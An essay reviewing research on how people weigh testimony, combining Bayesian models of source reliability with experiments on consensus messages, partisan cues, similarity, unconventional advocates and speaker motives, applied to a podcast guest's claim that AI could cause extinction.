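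If the listener had first given the claim a 0.5 chance of being true, her belief would have risen to 0.75 and her trust would have stayed at 0.5. In general, trust falls when h is smaller than a, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable speaker is to make it.

The model also gives Hume's test a number. With a = 0.5, a single report makes the claim more likely true than false only if

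r > 1 − 2h

If a claim has a 5% chance of being true, the listener must be more than 90% sure beforehand that the speaker is reliable, and if the chance is one in a thousand, more than 99.8% sure.

The probability that an unreliable speaker would make the claim, a, matters as much as trust does. If a is 0.05, one report raises the listener's belief from 0.05 to about 0.53 and leaves her trust at 0.5. If a is 0.9, her belief rises only to 0.10 and her trust falls to 0.05. Cranks and attention-seekers often predict doom, so a listener may well assume a high value of a for a guest who talks about extinction. She would probably assume a lower one for a dull technical claim that nobody would bother to invent.

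Real speakers don't fit neatly into these two types. An honest expert can be wrong, which the model rules out for a reliable speaker. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. A lobbyist, for example, says whatever helps his client, and a habitual liar is wrong more often than random guessing would be. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere therefore lets reliability range from always right to always wrong. A claim from a speaker at the lower end is evidence that the claim is false.

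### Several speakers, or one speaker several times

A second guest who has reached the same conclusion independently gives the listener new evidence. With the values above, each independent report triples the odds that the claim is true. The listener's trust in the original guest also recovers, because the agreement of others makes it less likely that he was talking at random. Someone who repeats the original guest gives her no new evidence.

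| Reports heard | Belief if independent | Trust in the original guest if independent | Belief if all the rest are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Four | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Four independent speakers must make the claim before the listener trusts the original guest more than she did before he spoke. If she hears only him, she may never learn that others agree.

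Agreement on an unlikely story can be more convincing than agreement on a likely one. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) examines this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. In their example, witnesses pick a culprit from a line of equally likely suspects, and unreliable witnesses pick at random. If each witness has a 0.5 probability of being reliable and one witness picks a man out of twenty, the probability that he is guilty is 0.53, compared with 0.75 if there are only two suspects. But if two witnesses independently pick the same man, the probability is 0.96 with twenty suspects and 0.90 with two. This is because unreliable witnesses would often agree by chance on one of two men, but rarely on one of twenty.

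This reasoning applies only weakly to claims that AI will cause extinction. Two people could easily invent the same story about AI, since they have probably seen the same films. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they gave the same unusual technical reason and neither had heard it from the other.

### Whether people update claim and speaker together

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people use the source to judge a claim and the claim to judge its source. Participants read short scenarios in which, for example, a clinical nurse or a drug addict recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a bad cough. Some participants rated the claim on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made it. Others rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the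 claim.

Learning that a reliable speaker had made the claim raised its rating by 1.84 points, and learning that an unreliable one had made it lowered the rating by 0.72. In a replication with a different sample, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. These results fit Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which an unreliable speaker can never lower belief in what he says. But participants rated how convincing the claim was, not how likely it was to be true. A recommendation of valium may sound less convincing from a drug addict without seeming less likely to be true.

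The evidence that a claim changes how reliable its speaker seems is more mixed. Expected claims raised the speaker's rated reliability by about half a point in both samples. Unexpected claims lowered it, although nobody had told participants that these claims were false. The drop was 1.12 points in the original sample but only 0.20 in the replication, with an interval from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22.

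In a further experiment with 416 people, Collins and colleagues tested the effect without asking about reliability. Participants overheard a speaker make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a second claim by the same speaker, such as the nurse's statement that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Ratings of the second claim were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one (d = 0.38). Compared with hearing no earlier claim, hearing an unexpected one lowered ratings by about 0.56 points, whereas hearing an expected one raised them by only 0.09. Some advocates of unusual causes describe this loss as spending "weirdness points".

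So a guest who opens with extinction may make the listener less likely to believe whatever he says next, even on another subject. Under the model, this could also increase disagreement between listeners. If two listeners both start with r = 0.5, but one gives extinction a 5% chance and the other 80%, their trust in the guest after he asserts it is 0.09 and 0.62 respectively. If he then makes a new claim that both consider a toss-up, the sceptical listener's belief in it rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the other's to 0.81. They now disagree about a second subject, even though both heard the same words and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

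People also seem to combine the quality of an argument with the reliability of its source roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Collins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hahn, Harris and Corner on an invented energy drink. The argument for the drink used either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. Good arguments from the reliable source were more convincing than the separate effects of argument and source would predict if added together. This is the pattern expected if the two multiply, since good evidence should count for little when the person passing it on may have made it up.

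Trust also recovers when others agree, as the model predicts. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to fall by more than 30% within six months. Participants read that the historical rate was 5%, but their average estimate was 32%. They rated economists' reliability at 60%. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain of a crash.

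After the first economist's forecast, participants thought a crash was more likely but trusted him less. Their trust in him rose again as the other economists agreed with him, although he had said nothing more. With these starting values and a = 0.5, the model predicts that trust in him would fall from 60% to 49% and then rise to 66% after a second economist agreed. Madsen and colleagues tested only the direction of the changes, so the experiment supports the general pattern but not the exact formula. Trust changed little when biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already expected.

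Participants then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school and held the same theories. If the school had a bad reputation, belief and trust both fell considerably. In a second experiment with 100 new participants, nobody knew whether the school was good or bad, and belief and trust still fell. They did not fall reliably when participants learned that the experts came from different schools. The direct comparison between these two groups was inconclusive for the crash, so the evidence is better for the salmon.

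This kind of partial dependence is more common than outright copying. Three AI researchers who warn of extinction may never have discussed it with one another, but they may have read the same books and worked in the same few laboratories. Their warnings together are stronger evidence than one researcher's warning, but weaker than warnings from three independent researchers.

### Copies that look like a crowd

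People who can allow for informants sharing a school still often fail to allow for reports sharing a source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

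Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group that read one article on each side. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, which was not significantly different. Participants had noticed the sources, since they could pick them out of a list afterwards. In a second experiment, the articles were students' essays about a Swedish tax policy, all based on the same six facts. Agreement rose by 12 points with four sources and 11 with one. In a third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion, and the gains were 14 and 11 points.

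These figures suggest that copies had about 85% of the effect of independent sources. With groups of 80, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.44 or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme answers from the third experiment, copies counted for significantly less than independent sources, though still for more than a single article.

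In a fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find several articles more believable if the articles had separate sources or the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Among those who had chosen separate sources, independent experts raised agreement by 20 points and the repeated expert by 14. Yousif and colleagues treat this as further evidence of the illusion because the difference was not significant. But with about 40 people in each group, a six-point gap could also mean that people partly discounted articles that repeated a source.

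Participants did give less weight to repeated reports from the same source when the question was whether a bear had appeared on a school campus. Agreement rose by 23 points when four pupils each reported the bear, but by only 4 when four articles quoted the same pupil. Anyone can see a bear, so quoting the same witness again obviously adds no evidence.

Copies of an economic forecast may deserve some weight, because if four journalists all choose the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, their choice would raise r, the initial trust in her. If r rose from 0.5 to 0.8, her forecast would multiply the odds by nine instead of three, as much as two independent forecasts from economists with r = 0.5. This explanation works less well for the students, who knew little about tax, though they too might have picked the source they found most persuasive.

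Readers may also doubt that different experts are independent, since economists often use the same data. Later experiments support this explanation. When researchers made it clear that the experts had relied on separate data, people gave them more weight than one expert repeated. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* states a similar condition in its title. But many people seem to miss the distinction between several experts and one expert repeated. In an experiment with invented social media posts, only 23% of participants consistently preferred several experts.

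Podcast listeners can't easily tell whether programmes that discuss the same claim are independent sources, because nobody shows them a list of sources. Ten programmes may discuss extinction from AI because their hosts all read the same interview. The repetition could make the claim more believable both because the hosts seem to agree and because familiar claims are easier to process.

### Telling people that experts agree

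A consensus message states how many experts accept a claim, for example that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. The listener no longer has to judge one speaker or count the others. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues called perceived agreement among scientists a "gateway belief". They proposed that correcting people's perception of this agreement would change their own beliefs, which would make them more worried and in turn more willing to support action.

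Telling people that scientists agree on a claim changes their estimates of that agreement much more than their own belief in the claim. In 2022, van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised estimates of scientific agreement by g = 0.55 but belief in the scientific claim by only g = 0.12. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the message had a 65% chance of giving a higher estimate than someone who didn't, and a 53% chance of holding a stronger belief.

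Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested a message about the climate consensus on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It made their estimates of scientific agreement more accurate (d = 0.47), but it only slightly raised their beliefs about climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and their worry (about 0.05). It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that most climate scientists also consider the situation a crisis made no further difference.

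Critics argue that even the larger effect means little. Someone who has just read "97%" may simply repeat the number when asked how many scientists agree. The evidence that this estimate then changes other beliefs is partly correlational, because researchers randomly assign the message but not the estimate. Dan Kahan and colleagues add that people are more willing to call a scientist an expert when he takes their own group's side, so a person can accept that the experts agree and still reject them. Another objection is that a consensus about causes does not show what governments should do, which is what much of the political argument is about.

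Supporters answer that the messages are short and cheap, and that a small average effect can matter across millions of people. A study from the Czech Republic also supports their case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bartoš and colleagues found that many people there thought only half of doctors trusted the new vaccines, when the true figure was about 90%. People who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to be vaccinated over the following nine months.

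Most people in the climate experiments had heard about the subject for years, and many had made up their minds. The Czech participants were judging a new vaccine and were badly mistaken about what doctors thought, which may be why the message changed their behaviour. This is a reason to expect larger effects on unfamiliar claims than on climate change, though one trial cannot establish it. Such a message also requires a consensus, and AI experts disagree about extinction.

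### Doubting what is true

Vigilance fails when people accept false claims or reject true ones. Pfänder and Altay compared these two errors in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. In each experiment, participants rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false.

People were good at telling true news from false news (difference in ratings, d = 1.12). They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). On a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 1 (completely accurate), the unweighted average rating was 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. The average was therefore 0.36 from the ideal rating for false news and 0.40 from it for true news.

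This small excess of doubt would matter more outside the laboratory, where most news is true. If 95 of every 100 stories a person saw were true, and the average ratings were her chances of believing them, she would doubt 38 true stories and believe about two false ones.

The size of the excess depends on how researchers ask the question. It was 0.51 in experiments with four-point scales but almost zero with seven-point scales. It was also larger for headlines with pictures than for plain ones, perhaps because those with pictures looked more like social media posts. Participants who rate a series of headlines for accuracy can guess that some are false, which may make them more suspicious than they would be in everyday life.

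Politics made a clearer difference. People were not significantly too doubtful of news that suited their own side (d = −0.20), but they were markedly too doubtful of news that suited the other side (0.58). They were not significantly worse at telling true news from false in either case. Neither doubt nor the ability to tell true from false differed significantly between experiments that showed the source of the news and those that did not, although this comparison was not between groups in the same experiment.

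Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from making them doubt false news. Their result doesn't show whether listeners are too sceptical about extinction from AI, since no fact-checker can rule on that claim. It is evidence against the assumption that people readily believe any alarming story. People may doubt a true warning more than they should if it sounds strange.

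### When it is reasonable to go by the speaker

When people lack the knowledge to judge an argument, the speaker's reliability is often the best evidence they have, and ignoring it would make their beliefs less accurate. For example, a patient can reasonably take a doctor's advice without reading the medical literature, because she could not assess the studies well and the doctor probably can.

Philosophers disagree about how far such deference should go. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's view should replace the hearer's own reasons, because a hearer who adds her own amateur judgment will usually do worse. Jennifer Lackey objects that a hearer who set her own reasons aside could not notice when an authority said something outrageous. Bovens and Hartmann's model is consistent with Lackey's view, since the hearer in it keeps her own estimate of the claim and trusts the source less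 after an implausible statement.

A listener who uses a claim to judge the speaker reasons in a circle if she counts the claim's implausibility twice. In the example where she initially gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, one report should raise her belief to 14% and lower her trust in the speaker to 9%. Suppose she then decides not to listen to a man she hardly trusts, so she returns to her original 5% and applies the lower trust to the same report. Her belief ends up at 6%, and she has in effect ignored him. Her only reason for trusting him less was that his claim seemed unlikely, and the first calculation had already allowed for that.

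Choosing experts by their conclusions and then citing their agreement as evidence is also circular. A listener who counts only worried researchers as serious will find that the serious ones agree, and so will a listener who dismisses all the worried ones as alarmists. A less obvious version arises when people enter a field because they already hold its central belief, so a survey of researchers who study extinction from AI partly measures who chose to study it.

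Even without such mistakes, hearers learn little by judging speakers on how well they fit the hearers' own opinions. Ulrike Hahn and two colleagues (2018) simulated agents that each received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability. Agents that adjusted their trust after every report ended up with beliefs roughly as accurate as those of agents that kept it fixed at two thirds. When the adjusting agents began by trusting a source that was systematically wrong, they did not find out, because its consistent reports convinced them and so seemed to confirm that it was reliable.

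The listener needs evidence about the speaker that does not depend on the disputed claim. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two disagreeing experts, and listed five things she might use: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He warned that the number of people who agree with an expert adds no evidence if they are followers who would repeat whatever their guru said, because they would agree just as readily if he were wrong.

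Goldman thought track records were especially useful, because a novice who can't follow the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. But a guest who has warned about AI for years has probably also predicted what the systems would be able to do by a certain date, which the listener can compare with what happened. Accurate predictions would show that he understands how fast the technology improves. They would be weaker evidence that he is right about extinction, which also depends on what the systems do with their abilities and how people respond.

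## Group membership, similarity, unconventional manner and motive

Few podcast listeners look up a guest's old predictions. They are more likely to notice which political side he seems to be on, whether he resembles them, how odd he seems and what he might gain from persuading them.

Social cues like these can change an opinion in two ways. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people treat what others think as evidence about the world, from normative influence, in which they go along with others to win approval or avoid disapproval. Approval should matter less when nobody can see a person's answer, so comparing private and public answers is a rough way to separate the two. Deutsch and Gerard asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Those who answered anonymously followed the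 others less often, but some still did.

### Following one's party

For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen recruited strongly liberal and strongly conservative students who had firm views on welfare. They read an invented newspaper report about a welfare proposal. In one version, a family with one child would get almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other, it would get $250 a month and partial insurance, and payments would stop after 18 months. According to the report, either 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10% of Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

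On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals rated the proposal 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group preferred the version that suited its own ideology. The party's position changed ratings by more than two standard deviations, measured within each condition. The average effect of credibility on people with no attitude and little knowledge was 0.75.

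In a second experiment with 54 liberal students, Cohen told half of them nothing about which party supported the proposal. They preferred the generous proposal (4.75) to the harsh one (3.31). He told the others either that Democrats supported the harsh proposal or that Republicans supported the generous one, and they preferred the harsh proposal (5.00) to the generous one (3.20).

In a third experiment, students who knew the parties' positions listed about as many thoughts and recalled about as many details as those who did not, so they had not simply skipped the details. The party's position seems to have changed what people thought they were reading about. In a fourth experiment, liberals read about a job training programme, and hearing that Democrats opposed it lowered their average support from 4.97 to 3.67. They were also more likely to describe it as offering menial work or the minimum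 wage, and less likely to mention good pay or effective training. The slant of their thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect on their attitudes. This resembles the XT-100 experiment, where the source influenced careful readers' interpretation of an ambiguous description.

Participants did not notice this influence. In the first experiment, they said that the details of the proposal had shaped their opinion much more (5.71 out of 7) than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). So asking listeners whether a speaker's politics affected them is a poor way to find out.

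Cohen argues that people use their party's position to judge whether a policy fits their values, which would make the influence largely informational. In a small follow-up that supports this argument, 29 liberals sealed their anonymous answers in envelopes and put them in a box. Democratic opposition still lowered their support from 5.20 to 4.07. Fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation, though people may also want to feel loyal in private.

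These experiments are only a partial guide to unfamiliar claims because, although the proposals were new to the students, Cohen had chosen students with strong feelings about welfare. Their self-rated knowledge made no detectable difference in the second experiment, but that experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Knowledge did matter in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019), which used real statements by Donald Trump. Republicans who knew little about politics were among those most likely to follow him, whether the statement was liberal or conservative.

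### Arguments against the party's position

In Cohen's first experiment, people's opinions depended on the party's position and hardly at all on the content of the policy. John Bullock found otherwise in 2011, when he gave Americans news articles that described changes to health care for the poor in some detail. He varied both the changes and the parties' positions on them, and the content affected opinions at least as much as the positions did. Knowing the parties' positions did not make people think less about the policy. Bullock added that people seldom have this much information about a policy outside an experiment.

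Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran a much larger experiment, described in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, to test whether loyalty to a leader stops people from being persuaded by opposing arguments. In September 2021, they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. For each of several issues, participants saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) gives an example: Trump had said waterboarding works, and some of his voters read that a Senate report had found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

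The design allows the influence of the leader and that of the message to be separated:

A = b₀ + b₁C + b₂M + b₃CM

Here A is the average attitude, C is 1 if people saw the leader's position, and M is 1 if they read the opposing message. C and M are otherwise 0. If loyalty made people ignore arguments, b₃ would cancel most of b₂, the effect of the message on its own. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. The message changed attitudes by a similar amount whether or not people had just seen that their leader disagreed with it.

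The leader's position still often moved attitudes more than the message did. Suppose that position moves people 0.6 points towards the leader and the message moves them 0.4 points away. Someone who sees both ends up 0.2 points closer to the leader than someone who sees neither. An observer might conclude that she had ignored the message, although it moved her the full 0.4 points.

Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but the result still comes from a single survey of 24 issues, many of them familiar ones such as the death penalty. Voters may already have known their leader's position on some of them. They also saw his position without the supporting talking points that friendly media would normally add.

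According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. The elaboration likelihood model may explain this, since people who want to think an issue through still need information to do so.

For unfamiliar subjects, the most useful evidence here comes from an experiment on solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compared messengers from the reader's own party with messengers from the other party. These are the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10:

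| Readers and measure | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, trust in the messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 | 1.03 |
| Republicans, support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 | 0.37 |
| Democrats, trust in the messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 | 1.26 |
| Democrats, support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 | 0.41 |

Party affected trust in the messenger about three times as much as it affected support for the idea. These differences are far smaller than Cohen's, even though few people have a settled opinion on geoengineering. This may be because a party's position influences people much more than the view of one member. Cohen reported where nearly a whole party stood, whereas here a single messenger belonged to one.

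This suggests that the guest's politics would only modestly affect whether the podcast listener accepts the claim, as long as the parties have no clear positions on extinction from AI. If one party adopted the claim and the other rejected it, many people might judge it on that basis alone.

### Advocates with recognisable values

A speaker can reveal which side they are on without naming a party. The cultural theory of risk classifies people's ideas of a good society along two dimensions. One runs from hierarchy, with distinct roles for different kinds of people, to equality. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, in which the needs of the group come first. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested whether people trust experts who seem to share their position on these dimensions.

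They chose the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan explained in *Cultural Advocacy of HPV Vaccine* (2007) that the proposal to make vaccination compulsory for schoolgirls was so recent that many people probably had no gut reaction to it yet. That makes the study one of the better tests of how people form a first opinion.

The 1,538 participants answered several questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning greater perceived risk. Some participants answered without reading any arguments. Others first read one argument for compulsory vaccination and one against. The rest read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books. One professor had written *The War on American Manhood*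 and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers assigned the professors to the arguments at random.

The largest differences were between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. These are the estimated ratings for a moderate member of each group:

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
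| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Own side's professor opposes or supports the vaccine, as expected | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same professors with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The two groups almost agreed before reading anything. They disagreed more after reading the arguments, and more still when the arguments came from professors who took the expected sides. When the professors swapped arguments, the difference nearly disappeared.

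The swap closed the gap by making one group less worried and the other more worried, and the average of the two groups stayed at about 2.85. A campaigner for the vaccine would therefore have gained nothing overall, although the public would have been less divided. Part of this symmetry comes from the statistical model, which assumes that each step in the distance between an advocate's values and a participant's changes the participant's rating by the same amount. The ratings in the last two rows are also estimates for the most extreme pairings of advocate and participant.

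Reading the arguments had a larger effect than swapping the professors. Participants who read the arguments without names saw more risk than those who had read nothing (2.81 against 2.31), while the swap changed each group's rating by about a third of a point.

Participants answered questions online about professors they would never meet, so the professors could hardly have pressured them to conform. Participants more likely took shared values as a sign of knowledge or honesty. Shared values are weak evidence that an adviser is right about a virus, since writing a book on American manhood does not qualify anyone to judge a vaccine. They are better evidence that the adviser has considered the drawbacks the reader cares about, such as interference in family decisions.

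A new subject does not have to divide people this way. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the earlier recommendation to vaccinate children against hepatitis B caused no controversy, and hepatitis B vaccination rates stayed above 90% while state legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine. Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted, so sexual transmission cannot by itself explain the fight over HPV vaccination.

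### Similarity and expertise

Listeners sometimes follow a speaker who resembles them over one who knows more. In 1965 the psychologist Timothy Brock reported an experiment in a paint shop. After a customer had chosen a paint, the salesman recommended one at a different price and said he had used it himself, on a job that needed either about as much paint as the customer's or twenty times as much. More customers took his advice when he described a job similar in size to theirs, although the bigger job implied more experience.

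The customers may have had a good reason, since someone who has just painted one room knows how a paint performs on a job that size. Similarity can therefore be a kind of expertise when the question is what will suit the listener, but it is less useful when the answer is the same for everyone.

In 1973, George Goethals and Eric Nelson tested how agreement from similar and dissimilar people affects confidence in a judgment. They asked students to compare two other students they did not know, then told them that someone else agreed with their judgment. Agreement from a dissimilar person gave participants more confidence about which student had done better academically, while agreement from a similar person gave them more confidence about which student they liked better. A shared bias is less likely to explain agreement on a factual question when the two people are dissimilar.

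Whether AI could cause extinction is a factual question, so agreement between people with little in common should count for more than agreement among people who resemble the listener. The listener might still prefer the judgment of someone like herself on whether the danger is worth worrying about or what to do about it.

The meta-analysis by Durantini and colleagues of 166 HIV-prevention programmes found that experts were generally more effective at leading them. Leaders also did better when they resembled the participants in background or behaviour, and in some groups similarity could make up for a lack of expertise. Groups with little social status or power were the most sensitive to who delivered the programme. Durantini and colleagues therefore recommended training health professionals from more varied backgrounds, so that the same person could be both an expert and similar to the participants.

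These programmes asked people to change a familiar and intimate behaviour, often in face-to-face sessions where the leader's approval could matter to them. The results may come from information, pressure or both, and they apply only loosely to a stranger who makes a forecast on a podcast.

Some differences between speakers also matter across group lines. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* tested which traits of writers predicted how persuasive readers found their arguments, within and across parties. Humility can't be randomly assigned, so its effect is hard to isolate, and readers' ratings of persuasiveness may differ from how much they change their minds. Still, speakers who readily admit what they don't know may lose less persuasiveness than they fear.

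### Spending credit on strange ideas

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credits" by being useful to the group and respecting its customs. The credits are the favourable impressions that others form of them, and each departure from the group's expectations uses some up. A member with many credits can propose something strange and get a hearing, but loses influence once the credits run out.

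Two years later he tested part of the idea with groups of engineering students who had to predict which choice would pay off in each round of a game. A confederate in each group was usually right, but in some rounds he broke the group's rules, for example by speaking out of turn or objecting to majority votes. The students followed him more as his record of correct answers grew. They followed him less if he broke the rules from the start than if he respected them at first and broke them later.

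The students could judge his ability from his record of correct answers but learn little about it from his rule-breaking, so their reaction to the rule-breaking looks more like punishment for not conforming. Even so, they learned about him over many rounds, whereas someone who hears a podcast guest for the first time has had no chance to give the guest credit.

Peter Hurford applied the idea to activism in a 2014 post that popularised the term "weirdness points". He argued that each unusual trait makes people take someone less seriously, so advocates should choose the unusual cause that matters most and be conventional in other ways. That could mean dressing normally and not bringing up several strange beliefs at once.

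In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, an unexpected claim made the speaker's next one less convincing, which supports the idea that strangeness reduces credibility. An expected claim hardly helped, so strangers seem to lose credibility more easily than they gain it. Hollander's game supports the advice to be conventional at first, in groups that meet repeatedly. Neither experiment tested whether there is a fixed limit on how much unconventionality people will accept from an advocate, or whether dressing conventionally makes an advocate's unusual ideas more acceptable.

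Odd behaviour can raise a person's standing. In 2014 Silvia Bellezza, Francesca Gino and Anat Keinan reported that assistants in luxury shops in Milan thought a customer in gym clothes was more likely to be able to afford the goods than one in a dress and fur coat. In another experiment, students thought more highly of a bearded professor in a T-shirt than of a clean-shaven one in a tie, provided that he taught at a prestigious university. The advantage depended on observers believing that the person was deliberately breaking convention. Wearing sandals may therefore raise the standing of a famous scientist but not that of an unknown campaigner.

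Hurford also treats each advocate separately, although listeners compare them. In experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. An eccentric advocate might therefore make a conventional one more acceptable, even without persuading anyone.

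### Minorities who do not give way

Hollander's account implies that an outsider should conform before dissenting. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that people could gain influence by dissenting consistently from the start. In 1969 he and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were confederates. When both confederates called every slide green, the other women called slides green in 8.4% of their answers. When the confederates did so only sometimes, the figure was 1.25%, and in groups without confederates it was 0.25%.

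The effect is small, but it is hard to explain as conformity, because agreeing with two people meant disagreeing with the other three. Moscovici argued that a consistent minority leads others to wonder why its members are so sure, and then to reconsider the matter. In 1982 Robert Bray and two colleagues compared consistent dissent with conforming first and dissenting later. Both strategies had some influence, and conforming first worked better among men.

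Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled 97 experiments on minority influence in 1994 and found that minorities had more influence when they held consistently to their position. Their effect was largest on private opinions only indirectly related to the message, smaller on private opinions about the message itself, and smallest on what people said in public. In an experiment by Juan Antonio Pérez and Gabriel Mugny, for example, students who read a minority's case for abortion rights did not change their views on abortion but became more favourable to contraception, which the text had not mentioned.

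Wood and colleagues concluded that people avoid agreeing openly with a minority because they do not want to associate themselves with deviants. This pressure to conform hides part of the effect of the minority's argument, apparently even when people answer in private. If the podcast listener thinks of those who fear extinction from AI as a fringe, she may reject the claim but become more favourable to testing AI systems before their release. A survey that asked only about extinction would miss that change. This example is an extrapolation, because most of the experiments concerned simple perception or well-known controversies, not forecasts about new technology.

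### What the speaker stands to gain

Listeners also consider a speaker's motive. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read a newspaper interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

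Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. *Knowledge bias* means that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided picture, and *reporting bias* means that he knows better but says what suits his audience. In their experiment, a politician argued for protecting the environment at the expense of a local company. Participants thought him less biased, and changed their opinions more, if he had a background in business or was speaking to a business audience. They seem to have inferred that the facts had probably led him to his position, since his background or audience would have favored the opposite one.

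A speaker's motive provides evidence about his reliability. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a claim is stronger evidence when an unreliable speaker would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose two equally knowledgeable speakers make the same claim in the same words, and each has an even chance of being reliable. The claim suits the first speaker's interests so well that he would make it 90% of the time even if he were unreliable, so hearing it from him roughly doubles the odds that it is true. The claim goes so strongly against the second speaker's interests that he would make it only 5% of the time if he were unreliable, so hearing it from him multiplies the odds by 21.

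The same reasoning may explain a result Cohen had not predicted. Students rated a generous welfare proposal higher than a harsh one when Republicans supported it (4.94 against 3.70). When Democrats supported the proposal, students preferred the harsh one (4.59 against 3.88), but this preference was weaker and only marginally significant. Cohen's possible explanations include trust in people who argue against their assumed bias, a preference for moderates, and closer attention to surprising messages.

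Later experiments tested factual beliefs, which are closer to acceptance of a claim than support for a policy is. Adam Berinsky (2017) studied the false rumour that the American health care reform of 2010 would create "death panels" to decide which old people deserved treatment. A correction was most effective when it came from a Republican politician, whose party stood to gain from the rumour, and it worked on both Democrats and Republicans. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) also found that Republican speakers corrected false beliefs about climate change most effectively.

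Outside such experiments the results are less clear. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a $100,000 advertising campaign that showed YouTube users 27 seconds of Trump's remarks about COVID-19 vaccines on Fox News. The campaign produced an estimated 103 additional vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at a cost of just under a dollar each. But the one-tailed p-value was 0.097, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 50 fewer vaccinations per county to 260 more, so the campaign may have had no effect.

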